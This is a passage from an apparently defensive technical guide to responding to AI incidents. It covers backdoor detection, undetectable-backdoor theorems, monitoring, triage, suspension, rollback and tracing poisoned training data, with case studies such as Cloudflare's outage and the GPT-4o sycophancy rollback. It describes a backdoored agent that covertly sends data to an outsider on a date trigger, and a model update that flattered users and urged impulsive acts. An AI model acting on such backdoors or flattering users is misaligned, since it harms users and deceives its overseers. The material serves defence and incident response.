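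The team looked for semantic backdoors, which respond to a natural kind of image, such as a certain type of object, rather than an added pattern. It measured success by Youden's $J$, the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. On one standard set of small photographs, $J$ was 0.86 with ordinary training, or two mistakes in 28 models. It rose to 1 when the authority requested training that makes a model resist small changes to its input. K-Arm, a more recent method in the line of *Neural Cleanse*, reached at most 0.36 on the same models, probably because it looks for small patches, which these backdoors don't use.

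This is a promising way to inspect a company that trains small models to order. For a large language model, the 28 comparison models would cost far too much. A passing result also covers only the model the company trained for the test, and the company might treat another customer differently.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent's actions can reveal a backdoor even if its answers look normal. Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, search a database or send a message. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor triggered by a system date in 2026. When the date matches, the agent makes one extra tool call that sends data to an outsider. The user gets the same reply either way, so someone who checks only the replies would not notice.

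The paper's defences inspect the agent's calls, which an operator can do without knowing the trigger. For example, a hospital's agent summarising a blood test needs to read one patient's record and has no reason to contact an outside address. Software separate from the agent can check each call against a list of what the task allows, block any that the list doesn't permit and keep a log. It will miss a harmful call that the list permits, such as one that writes a wrong dose into the right patient's record.

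A date is also an easy trigger to test for. The operator can run a copy of the agent in an isolated environment where its calls have no effect, give it the same requests with different system dates, and look for calls that appear only on some dates.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors cannot close every gap. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in the same sense in which a good cipher is unbreakable. Let $f$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde f$ one with a backdoor, and $T$ any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Then

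$$\Big|\Pr[T(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[T(f)=1]\Big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ is a security setting similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. In other words, the test suspects a clean model almost exactly as often as a backdoored one.

The attacker in this proof is whoever trains the model, such as a dishonest supplier. How much the proof covers depends on what the inspector can see:

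| Inspector's access | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All weights and training data | Models that use random Fourier features, an older technique that passes data through randomly chosen waves | A problem about solving noisy equations is hard |
| All weights and training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights | A problem about finding a faint pattern in random data is hard |

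In the first case, the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. Even an inspector who can query both the backdoored model and the clean original cannot find an input on which they differ. The proof does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

The other two results are stronger because they hold even when the inspector can see everything. The attacker secretly chooses the numbers that should have been random, but otherwise follows the normal training procedure on clean data, so data screening would find nothing.

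The second and third results do not cover the deep networks used in face recognition or language models. None of the results shows that backdoors from ordinary data poisoning are undetectable. These backdoors tend to leave traces, such as memorised examples and triggers that work even when incomplete, and Microsoft's scanner looks for both. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure trojans among the threats that still need research.

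The theorem means that no scan can certify a model from a supplier the operator does not trust. The operator can still limit the damage, for example with a check on tool calls, which can block a forbidden action however well the backdoor behind it is hidden.

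## From an alarm to a diagnosis

The cause of an alarm is seldom clear from the alarm itself. An intrusion detector may raise more false alarms because of drift, a lowered threshold, a poisoned update or a broken data feed, and each needs a different remedy. Brennen warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that finding the cause can take weeks, and therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. The plan sets out what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated.

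### What must exist before the alarm

The operator needs an inventory of its AI components and of everything that relies on them. For each model, the inventory should give the supplier, version, data sources, accompanying files and person responsible. When a supplier announces that a version is faulty, the operator can then find out in minutes whether it uses that version. The inventory should also record changes, because things can go wrong at data updates, at retraining and even during the response to an earlier incident (Turri, 2026, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*).

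The operator also needs logs. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, lists what to record for a language model in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), including the time, the person or program that made the request, the full input and output, the model's name and version, and any documents it retrieved or tools it used. Investigators need the full output because a language model's answers vary, so they may not be able to recreate a bad one.

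A line in the intrusion detector's log might record the time, the connection's features, the model version (31), the threshold (0.80), the score (0.83) and the result (an alert). Without the threshold, an investigator could not tell whether the alert appeared because the connection was unusual or because someone had lowered the threshold from 0.85. At about a kilobyte a line, a million events a day produce about a gigabyte of logs, which is easy to store. Medical records and camera images take more space and create a privacy risk, so operators have to decide in advance how long to keep them.

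Investigators judge what has changed by comparing the system with a known-good version, so the operator should store that version's hashes and normal measurements, such as the usual number of false alarms a day.

Someone on duty must also have the authority to act. In the coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, a machine-learning engineer carries it out, and lawyers give advice. A hospital cannot wait for a lawyer overnight, so it should get legal advice when it writes its plan and name a person on every shift who can decide to take a model offline.

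### Triage

The coalition divides the response to an incident into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. Triage, the first sorting of possible causes, falls under detection and analysis. It can follow this order:

1. Confirm the signal. Staff check that the measurement is right and that the change is larger than normal variation.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the model, settings, logs and any stored memory before changing anything.
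3. Rule out ordinary software faults, such as a blank column, a changed unit or a failed server.
4. Test for tampering, data poisoning, drift and bias, starting with the quickest checks.

Staff under pressure easily forget to preserve evidence. Restarting the server is a common first response to odd behaviour, but it reloads the weights from disk and erases any sign that an intruder edited the copy in working memory. The coalition's containment measures include resetting a chatbot's memory and deleting its conversation history, so it tells staff to make copies first. If people are in immediate danger, however, the operator should switch the model off at once and accept that some evidence may be lost.

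Software faults come early in the order because they are common and quick to check. According to Brennen, 95% of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The true share may be lower, since successful backdoors seldom make the news, but it is still sensible to suspect a non-malicious cause first.

NIST is planning separate guidance for attacks on AI and for misuse or malfunction (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). An operator facing an alarm does not yet know which of these caused it, so both sets of guidance would have to start with the same triage.

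The table lists common symptoms and how to tell their causes apart. Some of the checks use logs that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test inputs get new scores | Approved update, software fault, tampering | Compare hashes with the known-good version, then look for an approved change |
| An input column goes blank or shifts by a constant factor | Software fault, change of units, real change | Compare the original record or a second sensor with what the model received |
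| Errors jump just after retraining | Data poisoning, careless labels, training fault | Run the old and new models on the same trusted cases, then inspect the records added in between |
| Errors grow slowly | Drift, or slow poisoning if the model keeps retraining | Test the current model on old trusted cases; if it still gets them right, drift is more likely |
| Missed cases share an unusual word or value | Backdoor, natural weakness | Remove that feature from some inputs, add it to others, and repeat with a version from before the suspected attack |
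| Errors concentrate in one group of people | Bias from the start, or drift or a fault that affects one group | Compare the group's error rate now with its rate at launch, and check its sensors or cameras |
| A burst of user feedback favours one answer | Attempted poisoning, honest reaction to a real event | Check whether the accounts are new, share a location or respond at fixed intervals |
| A chatbot is wrong about one subject only | Altered document or memory entry, gap in training | List the entries it read for each bad answer and remove any they share from a test copy |

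### One alarm, step by step

The intrusion detector's control chart raised an alarm when false alarms rose from about 1,000 to 1,100 a day. Staff first check that the log does not count any alert twice and that analysts have not begun to dismiss alerts they used to escalate. They also check traffic, because a 10% increase would produce the extra false alarms even if the detector were working as before. Traffic is still 1 million events a day, so the false positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.11%.

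They copy the model, settings and logs, then check the inputs and find no blank columns or changed units. Next they replay 500 stored connection records. The scores, alerts, and hashes of the model and its settings all match the stored ones, which makes tampering unlikely. If the scores had matched but more records had raised alerts, they would have suspected the threshold. Poisoning is also unlikely, because the last retraining was three weeks ago and the rise began overnight.

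In the log, 92 of the 100 extra alerts a day come from 300 laptops. The IT department installed a new backup program on them the evening before the alerts increased. The program makes long connections at night, which the detector learned to treat as suspicious. Staff pause the program on half of the laptops, and the next night the extra alerts come only from the other half, so the cause is drift.

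An intruder could still be hiding among the new alerts. If analysts check 50 of them and find all 50 harmless, the share of real attacks could be as high as 6%, or about six a day. Checking all 100 of a day's alerts at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, which is worth doing at least once before anyone retrains the detector to accept this traffic. Staff should also find out who uses the laptops. If they all belong to the night shift, the drift has created a bias, because those employees now set off more false alarms than their colleagues.

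### Monitoring industrial plant

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. They advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component and to define a known-good state or limits of safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a backup. The logs should also record the AI system under its own identity, so that an investigator can see whether a changed valve setting came from the model, a person or another machine.

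The agencies' example is a predictive-maintenance model that recommends when to take equipment out of service. The model can read plant data but cannot send commands. A statistical program checks the model's downtime predictions for outliers and ideally displays the results on the screens engineers already use to run the plant. The operator logs the time, input and output of every recommendation, regularly has specialists try to attack the system, and restricts its network connections.

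If the model usually predicts four to ten hours of downtime a month for a pump and suddenly predicts 60, this monitoring will catch the change, but it will miss a normal prediction of six hours for a pump that is about to fail. Engineers need an independent check to catch that error, and the agencies recommend training them to compare the model's output with vibration, temperature and voltage readings or with what they can see and hear. Operators should also know how many false positives to expect for each real failure, though the guidance sets no alarm levels.

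### What specialists find difficult

For their March 2026 NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the operator monitors |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether its infrastructure provides steady service |
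| Human factors | How people use and understand it |
| Security | Attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people |

Several of the difficulties they found affect diagnosis directly. Drift is hard to detect without timely labels. Logs are scattered because one answer may pass through the operator's software, a cloud company and the supplier, which each keep their own records. The coalition's remedy is to give each request a number that appears in every log, which works only if all the companies use it.

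Information from suppliers is also incomplete. Workshop participants complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data, and privacy law or customer contracts may prevent a supplier from sharing its logs. Some participants did not know what would happen after monitoring detected a problem, and one asked who could act on it.

The report collects opinions and does not measure how often these difficulties delay a diagnosis. Still, naming a person with authority and a containment plan would answer that participant's question and take little effort.

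### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Even a supplier with full access to its own system can struggle to diagnose a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure faults that made its Claude models' answers worse that August and early September:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% went there.
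- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The models sometimes dropped the likeliest next word from consideration. The fault came and went with unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

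Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late that month because the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. The complaints also contradicted each other, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. For example, if 16% of requests went to faulty servers and each user made ten requests, random routing would send 83% of users to a faulty server at least once. If each user stayed on one server, only 16% of users would reach a faulty one, but it would handle all ten of their requests.

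Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can also lower the share of correct answers by at most 0.8 percentage points, a drop that is hard to distinguish from noise. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the bad answers.

In a similar case, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in products built on Claude. The underlying model service was unaffected. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. One fault, which repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, took more than a week to track down. Another change, a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short, passed weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed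 a 3% drop on one of them.

In both years, users noticed the decline before it appeared in the evaluations. A hospital should therefore log nurses' complaints with the time and the system's version, so that investigators can compare them with the record of changes.

### Too many alerts, too much trust

Many security teams cannot investigate all their alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams could not keep pace and, in many organisations, nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. Investigating 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, the work of nearly 94 full-time analysts. The company TandemTrace sponsored the paper, according to its publisher, the SANS Institute.

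Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a lower figure, an average of 28%, from a survey of 250 professionals by the company Prophet Security. Of those surveyed, 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. These are staff estimates, and the companies behind them have a commercial interest in the problem, so its exact size is uncertain. Operators should still be wary of adding monitors, because every false alarm takes time from the alerts already waiting.

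People can also trust a model too much. *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a summary by the software company Elastic, reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic considers analysts' trust in these tools the biggest AI risk in such centres, but the figures do not show how often analysts accept wrong results. More direct evidence comes from the British police inspectors, who found that some investigators relied on face matches without the required checks. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that industrial plant staff who depend on AI may miss a hazard that the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

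An operator can measure how much analysts over-rely on the model by adding old cases with known answers to their queue, including some the model got wrong, and counting how many of those mistakes the analysts catch.

### When only the supplier can see the cause

The coalition's division of duties makes the supplier of a hosted model responsible for the model's robustness and for securing the computers it runs on. The operator manages prompts, filters outputs and detects incidents, and so has to notice faults whose causes only the supplier can see.

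Contracts can narrow this gap. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to require details of a product's AI features and a warning whenever the supplier discovers that the AI may give improper advice. The operator can help by reporting the exact times, versions, inputs and outputs of failed replays, because the supplier can look these up in its own logs, while a general complaint about odd alerts gives it almost nothing to search for.

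Sometimes the supplier cannot find the cause either. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change on that model as a precaution.

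## Suspending a model or rolling it back

An operator can suspend a model or roll it back before anyone knows what is wrong with it, as Anthropic did with the compiler fault. Operators usually try these remedies first because either one takes minutes or hours, while a repair can take weeks. But a suspended model detects nothing, and an older version may contain the same fault as the current one.

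### Degrees of suspension

Operators can suspend a model partially by reducing its autonomy instead of switching it off. In *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association advises health systems to treat an AI tool's autonomy as "a dial, not a switch".

The mildest step is to keep the model's recommendations but stop it from acting on them. A program that used to block network connections by itself would now only recommend blocking them, and an analyst would decide. This prevents wrong actions but does little about missed cases, because the analyst has nothing to review when the model misses an attack. It also changes nothing where a person already makes every decision.

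With a stricter threshold, the system acts only on the model's highest scores. This helps when drift or bias causes false positives, but the model will miss more real cases, which is why British police chiefs reversed their stricter face-search threshold within weeks. A stricter threshold is a poor defence against a backdoor, since a trigger can make the model give a wrong answer a high score.

The operator can also switch the model off for one function or at one site. A water company with a faulty sensor at one works can turn the model off there and leave it running elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported in June that police in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) describes an instruction to pause some, but not all,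 uses of generative AI in criminal justice work.

Shutting the model down completely is the safest response to suspected tampering, because an intruder who controls the server may also control any restrictions the operator places on the model. A shutdown also makes sense when staff cannot keep up with the model's output, as happened with the University of Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020.

### What the fallback needs

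A model is safe to suspend only if something else can do its work. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators of industrial plants to give every process that uses AI a failsafe that returns control to traditional automation or to people. They also advise operators to specify in supplier contracts when the operator may disable a product's AI features. Without such a term, an operator might have to ask the supplier to switch off a model that is giving dangerous advice.

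Simple rules often make a good fallback. A hospital can go back to a checklist of temperature, pulse and breathing rate, and a pumping station to a controller with fixed pressure limits. These are cruder than the model but easier to understand. But they should not depend on the same faulty data. If the record system is filling in normal temperatures for feverish patients, the checklist will fail along with the model.

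The fallback also needs enough people. Suppose a security model closes 600 of the 1,000 detections a company gets each day. If the model is suspended and analysts spend ten minutes on each of those 600, they have 100 more hours of work a day, which would require 12 or 13 extra people. Few companies have that many to spare, so the plan should list which detections staff may leave until later.

Those people must still know how to do the job. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports a warning from an executive at the American hospital group Banner Health that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. This is one person's judgment, not a measurement, but a hospital can test it on its own staff by switching the model off for a planned shift and recording how long the work takes and what they miss. These rehearsals also keep manual skills in use and give the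 operator a realistic estimate of the effects of a suspension.

*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere now design an AI tool's off switch before launch.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also call for preset thresholds at which control returns from AI to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They give no figures, since these depend on the plant. A water company might hand a pump back to its old controller whenever the model's pressure estimate differs from an independent sensor by more than 5% for three readings in a row. If the model controls the pump directly, the handover should be automatic, because the agencies warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. An engineer should have to approve the return to AI control,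 because otherwise the pump could switch back and forth every few minutes.

Setting the threshold in advance also protects the decision from last-minute pressure by people who rely on the model and have good reasons to keep it running.

### When suspension is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a model has an active backdoor, $L$ the daily loss the backdoor would cause and $C$ the daily cost of suspension. If suspension prevents the whole loss, the operator should suspend when

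$$pL>C\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If a company estimates $p$ at 5%, the loss at 2,000,000 dollars a day and the cost of suspension at 60,000 dollars a day, the expected loss from leaving the model on is $0.05\times 2{,}000{,}000=100{,}000$ dollars a day. This is more than the cost of suspension, so the company should suspend the model. The break-even probability is $60{,}000/2{,}000{,}000$, or 3%.

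A partial suspension may be better still. Suppose 80% of the possible loss would occur at one site, and switching the model off there costs 20,000 dollars a day:

| | Cost of suspension | Expected loss from the backdoor | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Suspend at one site | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Suspend everywhere | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

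With these figures, full suspension becomes the best choice only if the probability is above 10%.

The cost of suspension must include any harm caused by the fallback. If the old rules would let through attacks that cost another 50,000 dollars a day, $C$ rises to 110,000 dollars and the break-even probability rises to 5.5%. Leaving the model on is then slightly cheaper than switching it off everywhere.

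The answer also changes as evidence comes in. If a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors finds nothing, the probability falls from 5% to under 1%, provided the scanner can detect this kind of backdoor. The expected loss is then less than 20,000 dollars a day, and the company can switch the model back on. While the model is off, a test that shortens the suspension by a day is worth up to 60,000 dollars.

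The estimate of $p$ is the weak point, because no backdoors are known in working services and so there is no frequency to start from. The symptoms that raise suspicion usually have innocent explanations too. An expert who says 5% might as easily have said 1% or 10%, which fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

Judging whether the probability is clearly above or below break-even is easier than estimating it exactly. A good fallback also lowers the break-even probability by making suspension cheaper. If suspension cost only 2,000 dollars a day, the break-even probability would be 0.1%, and almost any serious suspicion would justify suspending the model. Some harms, such as deaths, are hard to express in money, and the law sometimes requires suspension regardless of the calculation.

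### The pause in Essex

*Live Facial Recognition* (Essex Police, 2026) gives a detailed account of a recent suspension. The force has regularly used live facial recognition since August 2024 and reports more than 120 arrests. It commissioned studies of the algorithm from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge results came first and showed that the software was significantly better at recognising Black men than any other group, so a Black man on the watchlist was more likely to be found than anyone else on it. Neither study found an excess of false alerts, which had been the problem in the national police search.

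The force stopped using the system, asked its supplier to improve the algorithm and waited three months for the laboratory's results. The laboratory also found that the software recognised Black men best, but the difference was not statistically significant. It found no significant bias of either kind at thresholds of 55, 60 or 65. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 except in an emergency, or above 55, because the system would then miss dangerous people. The force settled on 55.

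The pause became widely known only as it was ending. OECD's *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* (2026) is dated 18 March. Two days later, Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026), a campaign group's summary of BBC coverage, reported that the force was about to resume using the technology after revising its policies and updating the software.

Pausing was a reasonable response to one study, since officers could go on looking for wanted people in other ways. The case for resuming is less complete. Essex Police do not state whether the laboratory tested the updated algorithm or the old one. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The force found no disparity in its past alerts and arrests, but it does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot tell whether wanted people from each ethnic group had the same chance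 of being found.

### What a rollback must restore

Rolling back keeps the service automated, and so usually costs less than suspension. But a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights, and an old model in a new system may do worse than either complete version. The operator has to restore these parts together:

| Part | What can happen if it stays at the newer version |
|---|---|
| Weights | The fault remains, if training or tampering put it there |
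| Preprocessing | The old model reads a category number or unit as something else |
| Thresholds | The old model's scores run higher or lower, so staff get too many alerts or too few |
| Prompts | A chatbot follows instructions written for another model, or an intruder's |
| Reference documents | A planted falsehood keeps appearing in answers |
| Stored memory | False entries that an attacker added continue to mislead the model |

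Microsoft's alert-grading model uses a file that converts categories into numbers. If the older file assigned 12 to malware and the newer one assigns 12 to phishing, the old model running with the newer file will treat every phishing alert as malware without any error message.

Documents and memory are harder to restore than the rest because they also contain genuine new information. If a hospital restored its assistant's memory from last month's copy, it would delete a false dose, but also every allergy staff had recorded since. Using the log to remove the suspect entries one by one is safer.

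A rollback also does not undo what the system has already done. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) describes how Microsoft's email service began mistaking ordinary web addresses for phishing links on 5 February. The fault was in a detection rule, not a machine-learning model, but the aftermath would have been similar. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, Microsoft had released only some of the quarantined messages by 11 February. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), a notice to customers, lists the service as restored on 12 February. A hospital that rolled back a faulty model would likewise have to find and recheck every patient the model had passed over.

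### Staged release and automatic reversal

Operators can make rollback faster, and limit the damage, by introducing each new version gradually:

1. The new version receives live inputs in shadow running, and staff compare its outputs with the old version's.
2. It takes over a small share of the work, perhaps 1%, while the old version handles the rest.
3. Its share rises in steps, with a waiting period at each one.
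4. If a measurement such as the number of false alarms passes a preset limit, a program automatically sends all the work back to the old version, which has stayed loaded and ready.

A staged release works well for catching faults that are obvious and frequent. With 1% of its traffic, the intrusion detector described earlier would see 10,000 events a day and raise about 10 false alarms. If a new version doubled that rate, it would raise about 140 in a week instead of 70, far outside normal variation. The same traffic contains only about one attack a day, so a version that missed a tenth of all attacks would have a 48% chance of catching every one in the first week. A backdoor would probably pass every stage, because the attacker would wait until the release was complete before sending the trigger.

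### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score the likelihood that each request came from a bot. Its customers can use the score to block requests. The model needs a file that lists its features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new attacks. Cloudflare (2025) attributes an outage to a change in database permissions that filled this file with duplicate entries. The software that routes traffic normally used about 60 features and could accept at most 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the newer version of the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

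| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:32 | Staff start to investigate |
| 13:05 | Staff move two affected services to an older version of the routing software |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the cause and work on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and test the old file successfully |
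| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Cloudflare took more than two hours to find out what to roll back, then 53 minutes to restore it. Part of the delay came from updating its database machine by machine, which is normally a safeguard. During the update, the system could produce either a good file or a bad one every five minutes, so the network recovered and then failed again. This looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down, and some staff suspected that someone was targeting both it and the network.

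The older routing software was an imperfect fallback because it read the same file. It kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. A program that checked only whether the system was running would not have detected this error.

Staff had to stop the production of new files before putting the old one back, because a bad file could otherwise have replaced it within minutes. Cloudflare has since planned more switches that turn off a feature across its whole network and stricter checks on the files it generates itself. A simple size check that rejected the new file and kept the previous one would probably have prevented the outage.

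### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI took longer to reverse an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the fault was harder to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company moved traffic carefully to avoid new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

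OpenAI's stored tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy, released the update anyway. It later called the release the wrong decision.

The trial may have missed the problem because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users tend to reward agreement, so an automatic rollback triggered by falling ratings might never have started. Operators should therefore base automatic rollback on at least one measurement that the new version was not trained to improve.

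### When every stored version is poisoned

Rollback fails if the fault is older than every version the operator has kept. Suppose a company retrains its model every 30 days and deletes versions after 90 days. Poison enters the training data in time for the retraining on day 30, and staff discover it on day 120:

| Version | Contains the poison? | Status on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | No | Deleted on day 90 |
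| Day 30 | Yes | Oldest stored version |
| Day 60 | Yes | Stored |
| Day 90 | Yes | Stored |
| Day 120 | Yes | In service |

The company has four versions and no clean one. If $D$ is the time from the first poisoned retraining to its discovery and $I$ the interval between retrainings, the company must keep versions for at least

$$R=D+I=90+30=120\text{ days}$$

Retraining more often reduces $I$ but not $D$, which may be years for a well-hidden backdoor. Nobody knows $D$ in advance, so the safest policy is to keep some versions indefinitely, for example one from each quarter. Storing them is usually cheap, since even a 10-gigabyte model saved every month for ten years takes up 1.2 terabytes. The copies should be on a separate system where the accounts that run the service cannot change or delete them.

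If investigators know the trigger, they can test each stored version with it to find the earliest one that responds. The version before that is probably free of this backdoor. If they suspect poisoning but have no trigger, or if the attacker poisoned the data slowly over many months, they may not be able to tell which version was affected first. The operator then has to choose a version from before the attacker could have had access, and may be wrong about when that was.

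The operator must also stop automatic retraining before rolling back the model, or the next monthly run will train the old version on the same poisoned records.

### Old flaws and withdrawn versions

Rolling back to an old version, even a clean one, brings back every problem that later versions had fixed. If a hospital returned from Epic's newer sepsis model to the original, a much larger share of its alarms would be false. A police force that went back to an earlier face-search algorithm could bring back its unequal error rates. An attacker who knows a weakness in an old version could trigger a false alarm about the current one so that the operator reinstalls the old one. Operators should apply security fixes to the software around their stored versions and test the chosen version on recent cases before relying on it.

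A model's age matters more in some services than in others. A 120-day-old malware detector may be good enough for a few days of emergency use but a poor long-term choice.

Operators who use a hosted model may have no old version to return to. When GPT-4o began flattering users, only OpenAI could restore the previous version in ChatGPT. Suppliers also withdraw old versions altogether, and an operator then cannot restore its earlier system even if it has saved its prompts, thresholds and documents. A contract can require the supplier to keep the previous version available for a set period and to give notice before withdrawing it. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking whether a product can run on the operator's own premises or without a constant connection to the supplier. If it can do neither and the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the operator's only immediate protection is its fallback.

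## Retraining and repairing a corrupted model

When no clean version is left to restore, the operator or its supplier has to make one. Retraining is the obvious way, but training again on the same data produces the same fault. The work therefore has five steps:

1. Trace the misbehaviour to the training records responsible.
2. Clean the data, and block the account, supplier or sensor that the bad records came from.
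3. Retrain from a starting point older than the fault.
4. Test the new model.
5. Release it in stages.

A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded language model on its own records cannot remove a backdoor in the downloaded weights by cleaning those records. If someone tampered with the weights but the data is sound, the operator can usually reload a signed copy instead of retraining.

### Tracing a misbehaviour to its data

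An investigator would like to know how the model would have behaved without a given training record. Retraining once for every record would give the answer, but a million records would need a million training runs. Influence functions estimate it instead. Let $x_a$ be the input that set off the misbehaviour, and let $L(x_a)$ measure how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer. Removing the record $z$ from $n$ training records changes this by about

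$$\Delta L(x_a)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x_a)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the record's loss changes with the weights, and $H$ measures the curvature of the total training error around those weights. A large positive value means the attack would be weaker without the record.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, tried influence functions on a backdoored image classifier, and fewer than 69% of the records the method identified were poisoned. They attribute this to the method's focus on single records, since a backdoor needs many poisoned records and removing one of 5,000 changes almost nothing. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

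Their own method searches for groups:

1. For each record, it calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would move if the model forgot that record.
2. It sorts the records into two groups with similar movements.
3. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one group, then gives the copy the input that misbehaved. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that group is innocent.
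4. It sets the innocent group aside and repeats the process on the rest until it can remove nothing more.

In nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poison, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. The method took about an hour on a backdoored malware detector trained on 600,000 files.

These are excellent results, but the method needs the complete training data and the exact input that triggered the misbehavior. It finds only the poison behind that one event, so a second attacker's records would stay in the training data. In the main backdoor tests on images, 10% of the training data was poisoned, thousands of times the share that can compromise an intrusion detector.

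The operator also needs to log the source of each record, or it will know which ones are bad but not who supplied them. This is harder for hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their patients' records (federated learning), because no one holds all the data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing an error to the participants who caused it.

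### Cleaning the data from a few verified examples

An investigation may confirm only a few poisoned records by hand. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use such records to find the rest. Their method starts with 22 verified images: two confirmed poisons and two clean images from each of ten classes. A neural network trained on a separate dataset measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every other image $i$ and each verified image $j$. The image's score is a weighted average,

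$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

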